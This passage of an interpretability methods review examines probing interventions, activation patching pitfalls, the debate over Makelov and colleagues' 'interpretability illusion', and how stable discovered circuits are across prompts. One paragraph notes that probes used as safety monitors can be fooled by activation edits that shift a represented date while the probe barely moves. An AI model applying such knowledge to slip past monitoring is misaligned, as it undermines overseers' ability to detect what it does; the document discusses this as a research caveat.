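All the methods have a setting for the strength of the intervention. At zero strength, the intervention has perfect selectivity and no completeness. As researchers increase the strength, they change more of the target property but eventually damage the other property too. This makes positive results hard to interpret, because a powerful intervention may change the model's behaviour through this damage instead of through the target property (Davies and Khakzar, 2024, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*).

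If a weak intervention such as null-space projection has little effect on the answers, the model may still be using information that the intervention failed to remove. The low completeness of null-space projection may be partly an artefact, though, because every English subject is singular or plural. The validation probes were therefore never trained on activations that encode no grammatical number, and their results on such activations may be unreliable.

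It isn't clear which method researchers should choose. Canby and colleagues reported in their 2024 preprint that nonlinear methods were more reliable in early and middle layers, and linear ones in later layers. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they instead conclude that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable. Both versions report a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, so researchers are safer measuring both for their own intervention than relying on a general ranking. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores to compare methods on Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M.

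High completeness and selectivity scores don't prove that the intervention changed what the model uses. Completeness shows only that another probe reads the new value, and the model's later layers may read a different direction. Selectivity covers only the properties that the researchers thought to test, and in this experiment they tested just one.

### Random directions and matched sizes

Any large enough change to an activation can disrupt the model, so researchers need to compare deleting the probe's directions with deleting random ones. In the amnesic probing experiment, removing grammatical relations from BERT meant deleting 738 of its 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions also reduced it to 12%, so most of the damage came from deleting nearly every dimension. Removing parts of speech took 264 directions. Deleting those lowered accuracy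 by 32 points, while deleting 264 random directions lowered it by 4.5, which is much better evidence that BERT uses the information.

Deleting the same number of directions can remove very different amounts of an activation. On average, k random directions account for k/d of the squared length of a d-dimensional activation. Four random directions out of 2,304 account for about 0.17%, so deleting them should rarely matter. In the study of dates, the four damaging directions accounted for 26 times as much. A tougher comparison deletes the four directions along which the activations vary most. That caused a drop of at most 18.5 points, compared with 36 to 42 for the directions found by the search, so the amount deleted doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

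The truth-probe study has a similar weakness. Most items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are inactive on any given token, so deleting 16 random items removes almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues also report a better comparison. Deleting the 16 items most aligned with the probe removed 13.9% of the activation's length and changed 6% of the answers. Deleting 16 items that ranked highly in both lists removed 5.7% of the length but changed 12% of the answers.

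Zhang and colleagues directly matched the amount removed in an experiment on another multimodal model, Chameleon-7B. Removing the vision-language direction hurt spatial tasks by 15.2 points more than logical ones. When they removed random directions matched for size, the average difference was −1.9 points.

Steering needs the same controls. If researchers add a multiple of the probe's direction to an activation, they should also add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and token positions. *Shape Happens* makes a similar comparison for reasoning about time. Adding noise to a subspace identified as encoding time reduced accuracy from 81% to 45%, while the same noise in a random subspace changed it by about half a percentage point. Unlike in the study of dates, the model did depend on the identified subspace.

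A steering vector can have a larger effect than random vectors for a trivial reason. For example, a "same team" direction may overlap with one that raises the logit of "Yes". Adding it would then make the model say "Yes" more often without changing what the model represents about the teams. Researchers can test for this by also asking the opposite question, "Are they on different teams?" If the vector carries information about the teams, adding it should make "Yes" less likely.

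### When the intervention changes nothing

A model may store the same information twice. Suppose it stores copies x₁ and x₂ along two different directions and answers "Yes" if either is 1. When both are 1, setting one to zero has no effect, but setting both to zero changes the answer. Deleting one direction at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Zhang and colleagues suspect this kind of redundancy in Emu3, where two groups of layers affect the same spatial tasks.

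Later layers can also restore information that an intervention removes. In the counting experiment, patching the CLS token in the middle layers had little effect. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding information to the token after those layers, which would explain the result.

The probe's direction may also be a poor one to delete. Suppose an activation contains the numbers T + N and N, where T is 1 if the teams match and 0 if they don't, and N is unrelated noise. The probe can recover T exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Deleting that direction turns both numbers into N + T/2. The original probe now fails completely, but T still shifts both numbers, and a new probe can read it easily if the noise is small.

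Researchers can also estimate a direction from unsuitable data. Zhang and colleagues first derived a vision-language direction for Chameleon-30B from its token vectors and artificial token sequences. Removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. They then derived the direction from real images, processed in the model's normal way, and removing it lowered performance on spatial tasks by 33.2 points more than on logical tasks. Without the second attempt, they could have concluded that the model didn't use this information.

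Before treating a null effect as evidence that the model doesn't use a property, researchers should train a new probe on the altered activations to check that the information is gone. They should also delete all suspected copies of the information together and measure changes in logits, since an intervention can weaken an answer without reversing it. They also need a positive control, which is another intervention at the same layer and position that does change the answer. Most of the extra computation comes from running the model again for each intervention and each random control, which is modest for a short answer but adds up over many layers.

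Even if the intervention passes all these checks, the conclusion applies only to the layer and positions tested. The model may have used the information earlier, or may hold another copy elsewhere.

### When decodability is enough

Some questions don't depend on whether the model uses the information, such as how early in the network a property becomes linearly decodable, or whether a probe can predict that the model is about to give a wrong answer. Held-out accuracy, with suitable baselines and controls for confounds, is the right evidence for both. Authors can reasonably decline a reviewer's request for an intervention, as long as they don't also say that the model "uses" or "relies on" the property. They should be careful with "represents" too, because many readers take it to imply use.

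Probing can also help rule out that a model uses certain information. Elazar and colleagues argue that a model can't use information if a probe for it performs no better than chance. This is true for the best possible probe, but not for an ordinary linear one, which would miss the match between the two team names at layer 3.

A probe used as a safety monitor needs to give correct warnings, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads. But the probe may be easier to fool if the model doesn't use that direction. Fadnavis and colleagues altered activations to shift the date by 71 days in the directions their search had found, while the probe's reading was off by only 5.7 days. An ordinary user can't edit activations directly, but good accuracy on normal inputs doesn't show that a monitor would notice such a change.

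## What can an activation patching result fail to show?

Patching tests whether a model uses an activation by changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes. The size of the effect, and sometimes its existence, depends on the researcher's choices. Suppose the researchers in the invented study copy the layer 8 activation at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run and recover 70% of the preference for "Yes". With a different corrupted prompt, measure or replacement activation, the figure might have been 20% or 110%.

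### One changed field, or two

In a hypothetical model, one attention head compares two people's teams and another compares their cities. Matching teams add 4 to the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", matching cities add 2, and a constant subtracts 3. In the clean prompt, Ana and Ben both work for the design team in Oslo, so the logit difference is 4 + 2 − 3 = 3. Researchers could corrupt this prompt in three ways.

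| Ben in the corrupted prompt | Corrupted logit difference | Score for patching the team head | Score for patching the city head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for sales in Oslo | −1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Works for design in Lima | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Works for sales in Lima | −3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With only the first pair, where the city is a shared field, the researchers would conclude that the team head alone determines the answer. In the second pair, Ana and Ben are still on the same team, so the right answer is still "Yes", but the logit difference falls from 3 to 1 because the model partly relies on the city. The city head gets a perfect score on this pair for a change of only 2 units, while the team head's perfect score on the first pair reflects a change of 4, so papers should report the raw changes alongside the scores.

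The third pair separates the two heads only because the researchers already know which heads to patch. Researchers usually start by patching a whole layer. A model that compared only teams and a model that compared only cities could both go from +3 to −3 on this pair. In both, patching the activation that carries the comparison would restore all 6 units, so the result couldn't show which field mattered. Changing one field at a time answers this objection but requires an extra set of runs for each field.

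Changing a single field can alter two properties. Moving Ben from design to sales changes both whether the teams match and which team he is on, so a head that only copies his team's name will respond too. A useful control is to move both people from design to sales. The teams still match after this change, so swapping an activation that carries only whether they match should make no difference.

The choice of words to change also matters in real models. In the Mary-and-John task, three "name mover" heads copy a name to the end of the sentence. Zhang and Nanda (ICLR 2024) missed most of these heads when they corrupted the second "John", but almost all the techniques they tried found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

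A pair of prompts that differs in two ways can still be useful if the two explanations predict different answers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such pairs of multiple-choice questions. Suppose one prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, while another labels them P to S and the second is right. The researcher patches an activation from the second prompt into the first. The model should then answer B if the activation carries the position of the right option, or Q if it carries the letter.

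In Gemma 2 2B, patching a whole activation gave the output expected for the letter in 100% of cases at the best layer, but the output expected for the position in only 69%. Patching only the directions that distributed alignment search had found for position raised the 69% to 96%. A yes-or-no question about teams can't be used for this test, because the team and city explanations both predict "Yes".

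### An average that keeps the answer

Knocking out a head by replacing its output with an average over many prompts fails as a test if those prompts share the information the head supplies. In an early version of the work on the Mary-and-John circuit, the averages preserved information that helped the model do the task, so parts of the circuit wrongly looked unimportant.

The same mistake is easy to make in the Ana and Ben example. Suppose the team head adds 2 to the logit difference when the teams match and subtracts 2 when they don't. If the researchers average its output only over prompts in which the teams match, the average is +2. Replacing the head's output with this average on another matching prompt changes nothing, so the head appears irrelevant. If they instead average over equal numbers of matching and non-matching prompts, the average is 0, and the same replacement lowers the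 logit difference by 2.

Researchers can check whether averaged activations still contain information about the answer by listing which fields stay fixed in the prompts they average over. They can also train a probe on the averages from different groups of prompts. Wang and colleagues' published averages come from prompts with three unrelated names, which lack the repetition that the model needs to detect.

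### Noise and swapped words

Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words instead of swapping a word. Noise is convenient because it doesn't require a matching second prompt. But the noise in Zhang and Nanda's experiments had three times the standard deviation of the model's word vectors, which produces inputs unlike any the model was trained on.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped words on 145 pairs of prompts about facts, using GPT-2 XL. Earlier work with noise had found that patching the feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately) had the largest effect in the early-middle layers. They saw a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but little sign of it with swapped words. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they patched together.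 They don't conclude that the noise results are wrong. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave the sharper peak.

The number of layers patched together also affects the result. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of three, five or ten neighbouring layers using noise corruption, the peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers individually. The layers may jointly do something that none of them does alone, so the result is evidence about the whole window rather than the layer at its centre.

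Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts the model comes from the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. On normal prompts, the name mover heads give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a word swap, they show the same pattern with the names reversed. After noise is added, they give the two names similar shares, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

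The noise had therefore damaged something other than the information the researchers wanted to remove. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in a small model, but it is a good reason to swap words rather than add noise wherever a suitable pair exists.

Swapping activations can still put the model in an abnormal state, because activations that each come from an ordinary prompt may form a combination that never occurs in normal use. In the invented study, the patched layer 8 activation could indicate that the teams match while the activations at earlier tokens still contain "design" and "sales". Later layers receive both, and may not respond to the contradiction as they would to an ordinary prompt.

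### A measure that can't register harm

GPT-2 small also has two heads that lower the logit of the right name in the Mary-and-John task. Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured the effect of patching by the probability of "Mary". Corrupting the prompt had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so patching a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a fall of about 0.027. The missed head caused a fall of 0.022.

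They then used three unrelated names for the corruption, which cut the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. Measuring probability no longer revealed either harmful head, because the probability was already close to zero and could barely fall further. The logit difference could still reveal them, since logits can fall below zero.

Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference to find circuits and swapped prompts for their evaluations, on four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. This shows that the advice has remained a convention, but it doesn't test the advice independently, because they take the measure from Zhang and Nanda and don't compare noise with swapped prompts.

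### Restoring, destroying and backup heads

Patching the same head can give opposite results depending on whether the test tries to restore a behaviour or destroy it. Suppose a model answers "Yes" only if two heads both signal a match. Copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run doesn't restore the "Yes", because the other head still signals a mismatch. Copying one head's corrupted output into the clean run does remove the "Yes". If either head were enough by itself, copying in one clean output would fully restore the "Yes", and copying in one corrupted output would have no effect.

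With a circuit, researchers can also replace either the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues set out the four resulting tests.

| The model runs on | The researchers replace | What should happen if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| The clean prompt | The circuit, with corrupted activations | The behaviour disappears |
| The corrupted prompt | The circuit, with clean activations | The behaviour returns |
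| The clean prompt | Everything else, with corrupted activations | The behaviour survives |
| The corrupted prompt | Everything else, with clean activations | The behaviour stays absent |

The second and third tests both check whether the circuit is sufficient, but the second is less strict. When researchers restore the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, the clean signal can also spread through connections outside the circuit. In the third test, information from the clean prompt can travel only through the circuit. A successful restoration alone therefore does not show that the proposed connections are sufficient.

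Knocking out a head can understate its importance, because other heads may compensate. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference and a backup head normally adds nothing. If the backup adds 1.5 when the first head is knocked out, the logit difference falls by only 0.5, so the first head appears to contribute a quarter of what it does on an ordinary run.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues showing that such backup behaviour can make patching miss important components in large language models. Wang and colleagues had already found backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Researchers who see a small effect can also knock out the suspected backups, or measure what the head adds to the logits in a normal run, when the backups are inactive. Both checks take little work once researchers know where the backups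 are, but finding unknown backups means testing combinations of heads, whose number grows very quickly.

The same difficulty may help to explain a surprising benchmark result, in which exact patching did worse than an approximation of it. Mueller and colleagues ranked the connections inside each model by patching them one at a time, then built circuits from the top-ranked ones. They scored these circuits by their average distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is perfect. On the Mary-and-John task, exact patching scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen2.5 0.5B. Randomly chosen circuits in Qwen scored 0.72, while a method that uses less compute and only approximates the effect of each patch scored 0.01.

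Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which alone could explain its poor score. They also note that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many are removed together. The approximate methods share that second limitation, so the shortage of examples is a more likely explanation for the gap between them and exact patching.

### Faithfulness depends on the replacement

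Wang and colleagues' Mary-and-John circuit has a faithfulness of 87% under one testing method. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies and found that no two made the same combination of choices about how to test a circuit. They then varied those choices for the Mary-and-John circuit.

The circuit is a set of connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues tested it by knocking out whole heads. Knocking out a head affects every later component that receives its output, whereas knocking out a connection affects only one. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead of heads, faithfulness rose substantially. When they also limited each connection to the token positions that the circuit specifies, median faithfulness was well over 100%. They consider this worrying because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Faithfulness was lower when they replaced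 activations with ones from another prompt instead of with averages, and when they ignored token positions.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. In the earlier example, where the full model scored +1 and +5 and the circuit +5 and +1, the ratio of the averages was 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 500% and 20%, which average 260%. On the real circuit, the second method again gave much higher scores, and some individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Percentages can get this large when the full model's outputs for the two names are almost equal, because the divisor is then close to zero.

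Miller and colleagues argue that part of this variation comes from a real ambiguity about the task. They demonstrate it on a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because its weights were compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries only the position number, which is the same at a given position in every prompt. Replacing that signal with the one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems to lie outside the circuit. Replacing it with zeros removes the position number and breaks the program, so by this test the connection belongs to the circuit. The position is a shared field, like the city in the first pair of prompts above.

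An earlier comparison treated the circuit defined by zeroing activations as the correct one, and gave three automated methods low scores for failing to recover it. All three methods search by swapping activations or approximating a swap. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit defined by swapping, all three recovered it perfectly.

For the Mary-and-John task, the equivalent question is whether the circuit should include the mechanism that decides that a name comes next. The circuit includes it if activations are replaced with zeros, and excludes it if they are replaced with their average over similar sentences. Neither choice is a mistake, but a claim about "the circuit for indirect object identification" is incomplete unless it specifies which one was made. Authors can answer this objection by naming the replacement in the claim and reporting faithfulness under at least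 one other. Readers also need to know if the ranking of circuits changes.

Mueller and colleagues accept the argument that the replacement prompt largely defines the task, and they fix one for every example so that different methods face the same test. They also split faithfulness into two measures. Both begin with the circuit's faithfulness *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, after subtracting the score of a model with everything knocked out. The first measure is the area under the curve of *f*, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1:

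∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

where k is the share of connections in the circuit. A circuit with *f* = 1.3 improves the first measure but worsens the second by as much as a circuit with *f* = 0.7. Authors who want to explain everything a model does on a task, including the parts that hurt its performance, need the second measure.

The benchmark also compares circuit searches that use different replacements. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, one method scored 0.03 on the distance measure when it searched with swapped prompts and 0.28 with averages. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was smaller, 0.01 against 0.04, and there was no gap on the multiple-choice questions. But Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that searches with swapped prompts had an advantage, because all the final tests used swapped prompts too. The comparison supports Miller and colleagues' advice to match the search to the test, but it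 doesn't show that swapping finds truer circuits.

### Patching a direction can open a dormant pathway

The patches described so far replace the whole activation of a head or layer. Researchers who want to locate a single property, such as "same team", often replace only the part of the activation that lies along one direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

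Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers,

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

and computes the output 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The signal travels through h₃. Nothing reads h₁, and h₂ is always 0, although it would affect the output if it ever changed.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5. Replacing h₃ gives 2·0 + 5 = 5, the correct output for x = 5. We can instead patch along the diagonal direction, which points equally towards h₁ and h₂. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch must add 4 to the sum, 2 to each number. The hidden numbers become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5 again. The diagonal patch works even though h₁ never affects the output and h₂ never varies with the input. It takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and writes it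 into h₂.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the Mary-and-John task, the model keeps track of which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this information in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, and another in the hidden numbers of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. That layer compresses its 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation can't affect anything downstream. They patched each full direction and, separately, only the part of it that later components can read. In the residual stream, they took this to be the part that the name mover heads read.

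| What they patched | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

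A fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, as expected if the direction really carries the information. In the feed-forward layer, patching one direction roughly halves the preference for the right name, but patching the whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly increases it.

Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after they replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random matrices, and its effect was even stronger. An optimised search can therefore find a direction that changes the model's answer even in a layer that has learned nothing, just as a probe can succeed on an untrained network.

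The problem extends to editing facts. One method slightly changes the weights of a feed-forward layer so that, for example, a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other researchers had noticed that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that the edits are approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that the intervention had almost no effect once they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

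### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which several of them had helped to develop. They reject the word "illusion", arguing that activations in any network will vary partly along directions that later layers ignore. Because of this geometry, they say, finding that a useful direction has a component that later layers ignore isn't a sign of error.

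They support this with the copying network. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the genuine direction, but it too has a part that doesn't affect the output. In terms of (h₁, h₂, h₃), the direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the first part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ loses 80% of its effect and looks like an illusion.

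However, the counterexample depends on scaling. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and patching with a vector that short transfers only a fifth of the difference. If the researchers first stretch it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 and the honest direction passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that stretching would make the problem worse, but in this network stretching removes the problem. It also lets the diagonal direction pass, because the network's single output depends on only one direction and the readable parts of both candidates lie along it. The example therefore can't settle whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also call its labels artificial, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer would swap the roles of the directions.

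The reply is more convincing about the measurements. Patching the feed-forward direction reversed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as finding nothing. They also show that a percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate a tiny change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the model behaves almost the same. Makelov and colleagues answer that GPT-2 small starts from a clear preference (a logit difference of about 3.5), and that three components with as large an effect as the feed-forward direction would together reverse it.

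In their facts experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the second fact's answer, and would probably fail on any other facts. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Mary-and-John experiment, where the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the sentences used to find the direction.

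If a direction carries a signal that the model normally uses, the effect of patching it should not vanish when the whole layer is patched, unless something else in the layer cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that exact cancellation is possible and mathematically equivalent to their own description, but they find it implausible that so many layers would contain it. Wu and colleagues would count such cancellation as an interesting discovery about the network. Both readings are a problem for the claim that a model *uses* the direction, because in both cases the direction alone doesn't change the answer during an ordinary run.

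Researchers can respond with two tests that take little compute: patching the whole component, and patching only the part of the direction that can affect the model's output. They can also patch the residual stream instead of the inside of a feed-forward layer. Everything at a token position passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there.

The search method was later the best overall at locating named variables in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. It had little success with the "carry the one" step in addition, where it matched the predicted output at the best layer in 66% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B and 37% on Gemma 2 2B, which is about chance. These scores measure whether patches produce the predicted answers, and a patch through a dormant pathway would produce them too. Most of the tests use the residual stream, where that is less likely to happen, so the benchmark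 is better evidence for the method there than inside feed-forward layers.

### Several explanations of one behaviour

Even when every patch is sound, two different circuits can pass the same tests. Suppose five heads add 2, 2, 1, −1 and −1 to the logit difference, for a total of 3, and a knocked-out head adds 0. The first and third heads alone give 2 + 1 = 3, a faithfulness of 100%, and so do the second and third. Knocking out either pair leaves a total of 0, which destroys the behaviour, and neither pair contains an unnecessary head. Two teams could therefore publish different circuits for the same behaviour, each with perfect scores.

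Lan and colleagues cite a second 2025 paper, in which Méloux and colleagues argue that this may be a fundamental limit, because several distinct circuits, or several distinct high-level algorithms, can fit the same behaviour equally well. Lan and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) on causal abstraction, which tests whether swaps in a network have the same effects as swaps in a proposed algorithm. That work suggests the approach can become so permissive that researchers learn little from a match unless they restrict how the algorithm's variables may correspond to the network's activations.

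The dispute over group multiplication is a published example. In a mathematical group, any two elements combine to give a third, much as two shuffles of a deck of cards amount to a single shuffle. In the two contradictory studies mentioned earlier, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) each explained how small networks learn to combine group elements. According to Lan and colleagues, a 2025 paper by a different Wu and colleagues put the two explanations in one framework and found both partly correct, but not directly comparable because of how the experiments were done.

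That disagreement arose in toy models trained on a task whose structure was completely known. In a language model, researchers have far more components to choose from and no exact description of the task. As the five heads show, more patching on the same prompts won't necessarily distinguish between two candidate circuits. Researchers need prompts on which the two circuits predict different answers, such as prompts where the first head's contribution disappears and the second's does not. If they can't find any, they can still report that one circuit reproduces the behaviour and list the alternatives that scored equally well.

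## Does a circuit found with one synthetic template hold for other text?

A circuit can pass every patching test on the prompts that researchers used to find it and still not explain how the model handles other text. Suppose the researchers in the invented study find a circuit that compares teams in sentences such as "Ana works in Oslo on floor 3 for the design team". A reviewer may doubt that the model uses the same circuit for "Ana and Ben both belong to design" or for an ordinary email that mentions their jobs.

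Researchers use templates partly because patching swaps activations at matching token positions, so the two prompts must line up token by token. Changing "design" to "sales" keeps them aligned, but changing it to "human resources" adds a token and shifts everything after it. Templates also make it easy to change a single field and to know the right answer to every prompt. Natural text rarely offers all of these advantages.

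Reviewers object that a circuit found with one template may depend on the template's regularity as much as on the task. The same words surround each of its fields, and the important token usually sits at a fixed distance from the end.

### Circuit overlap

To compare circuits found with different prompts, researchers usually count the connections, or *edges*, that the circuits share. The *overlap* of two circuits (also called the Jaccard index or intersection over union) is

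edges in both circuits ÷ edges in at least one of them.

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they contain 140 different edges in total, so the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. This is lower than the 60% of edges that each circuit shares with the other.

Whether an overlap of 43% is high depends on two reference points. The first is the overlap expected by chance, which is about p/(2 − p) if each circuit contains a randomly picked share p of the model's edges. This is 1% for circuits with 2% of the edges and 11% for circuits with 20%.

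The other is the *split-half ceiling*. Researchers divide the prompts from one template into two halves, find a circuit with each half, and measure how much the two circuits overlap. Both halves use the same wording, so any difference comes from the choice of examples. If the overlap is 70%, and the circuit from a reworded template overlaps the original by 68%, then the rewording has changed the circuit very little.

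The ceiling varies a lot. In the preprint *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied how models grade text, such as by rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. They kept the 100 highest-scoring edges from each half. The average overlap between the two sets ranged from 22% for Gemma-3-12B on restaurant and shop reviews to 78% for Qwen2.5-14B on the same reviews, so no single threshold could define "the same circuit" for every model and task.

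### Resampling the prompts

A 2025 preprint by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. It analyses EAP-IG, a widely used method that estimates the effect of every edge without patching each one separately. The preprint reports that EAP-IG found significantly different circuits when given new prompts from the same distribution. Paraphrasing the prompts could also change the circuit dramatically, even when a person would consider the task unchanged.

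In their preprint *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the causes of this variance. They distinguish variation from resampling prompts, variation from rephrasing them, and variation between individual prompts. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who defended distributed alignment search.)

They trace part of the resampling problem to how EAP-IG scores edges. The method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. At each step it records the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in an edge's activation. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. This can credit an edge for changes that had no effect.

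For example, suppose an activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3 again, over three equal stretches of the input's path. The output follows it exactly in the first and last stretches but ignores it in the middle one. The edge really contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2/3 by the total rise of 5/3 and gets 1.11. It would rank this edge above one that steadily contributes 1. (The preprint prints both of EAP-IG's scores three times too large, but the ranking is the same.)

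Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step. In the example, it gives the correct 2/3. They tested CEAP and EAP-IG on subject-verb agreement, the Mary-and-John task, and a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found a circuit with each sample. In four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful. Some of the instability therefore came from EAP-IG itself, and researchers can reduce it with little extra computation.

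### Near-zero overlap between templates

Even with better scoring, circuits still changed when prompts were rephrased. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, drawn from several templates for the same task, and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

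Noise can't explain the pattern, because if circuits found with single prompts were mostly noise, they would not overlap within a group either. The circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M. The evidence is weaker for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, because the circuits did not reach the intended faithfulness even with 6,000 edges, about 20% of the total.

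The result is a problem for studies that average edge scores over several templates to find a single circuit for a task. If half the prompts rely on ten edges and the other half on ten different ones, all twenty edges get the same average score. A circuit limited to ten edges may then contain five from each set and be wrong for both halves.

Wu and colleagues go further, arguing that a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal" because people can express the task in a practically unlimited number of templates and researchers can't test them all. For the same reason, they argue, researchers can't reliably predict how a model steered through a task circuit will behave on an unfamiliar template.

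The argument depends on new templates continuing to reveal new circuits. Finding two groups among fifteen pairs of agreement templates doesn't show that they will. If a hundred more templates all fell into the same two groups, two circuits might cover the task well.

The two groups may also differ in more than their wording. In some templates, the noun that determines the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent". In others it comes earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the model has to carry the information that "senators" is plural to the end of the prompt. If this difference separates the groups, the near-zero overlap is less surprising, because only one group requires the model to move the information, even though the grammatical rule is the same. Comparing templates that differ in wording but keep the noun in the same place would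 test whether its position explains the low overlap.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether sparse models rely on a single circuit. Gao and colleagues (2025) had trained models to write code with most of their weights set to zero, which makes their circuits smaller. When the task was to close a Python string with the right quotation mark, the average overlap between circuits found with different templates was 37% to 38% in two ordinary models and 21% to 34% in ten sparse ones. In a task about "else" and "elif", it was 39% to 42% in the ordinary models and 32% to 45% in the sparse ones.

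Sparsity therefore doesn't seem to merge the circuits. In some comparisons, overlap rose as the weights became sparser, but overlap between the two unrelated tasks rose too, so the extra shared edges may be used in many tasks.

These figures also qualify the main finding. The circuits contained about 5.2% of the edges, and circuits of that size would overlap by less than 3% by chance. An overlap of 37% means that two circuits of equal size share more than half of their edges. So the code models used partly different circuits for different templates, which is a much smaller difference than between two groups with almost nothing in common.

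### Prompts on which a circuit does badly

Even within one template, a circuit can do well on average but badly on particular prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the worst cases in three published circuits, including those for the Mary-and-John task and for completing a range of years. For each prompt, it measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, which grows as the two probability distributions move apart. The Mary-and-John circuit behaved quite differently from the model on some harmless prompts from its own task, even though only the values in the template's slots had changed.

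Wu and colleagues consider most of the variation between prompts harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as the distance between faithfulness and 1. In one agreement template in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached 20, and for some circuit sizes it reached about 80. The extreme values came mainly from prompts on which the full model's preference barely changed between the corrupted and clean versions, which made the divisor close to zero, as with the extreme percentages on the Mary-and-John circuit. The gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts when measured without the division.

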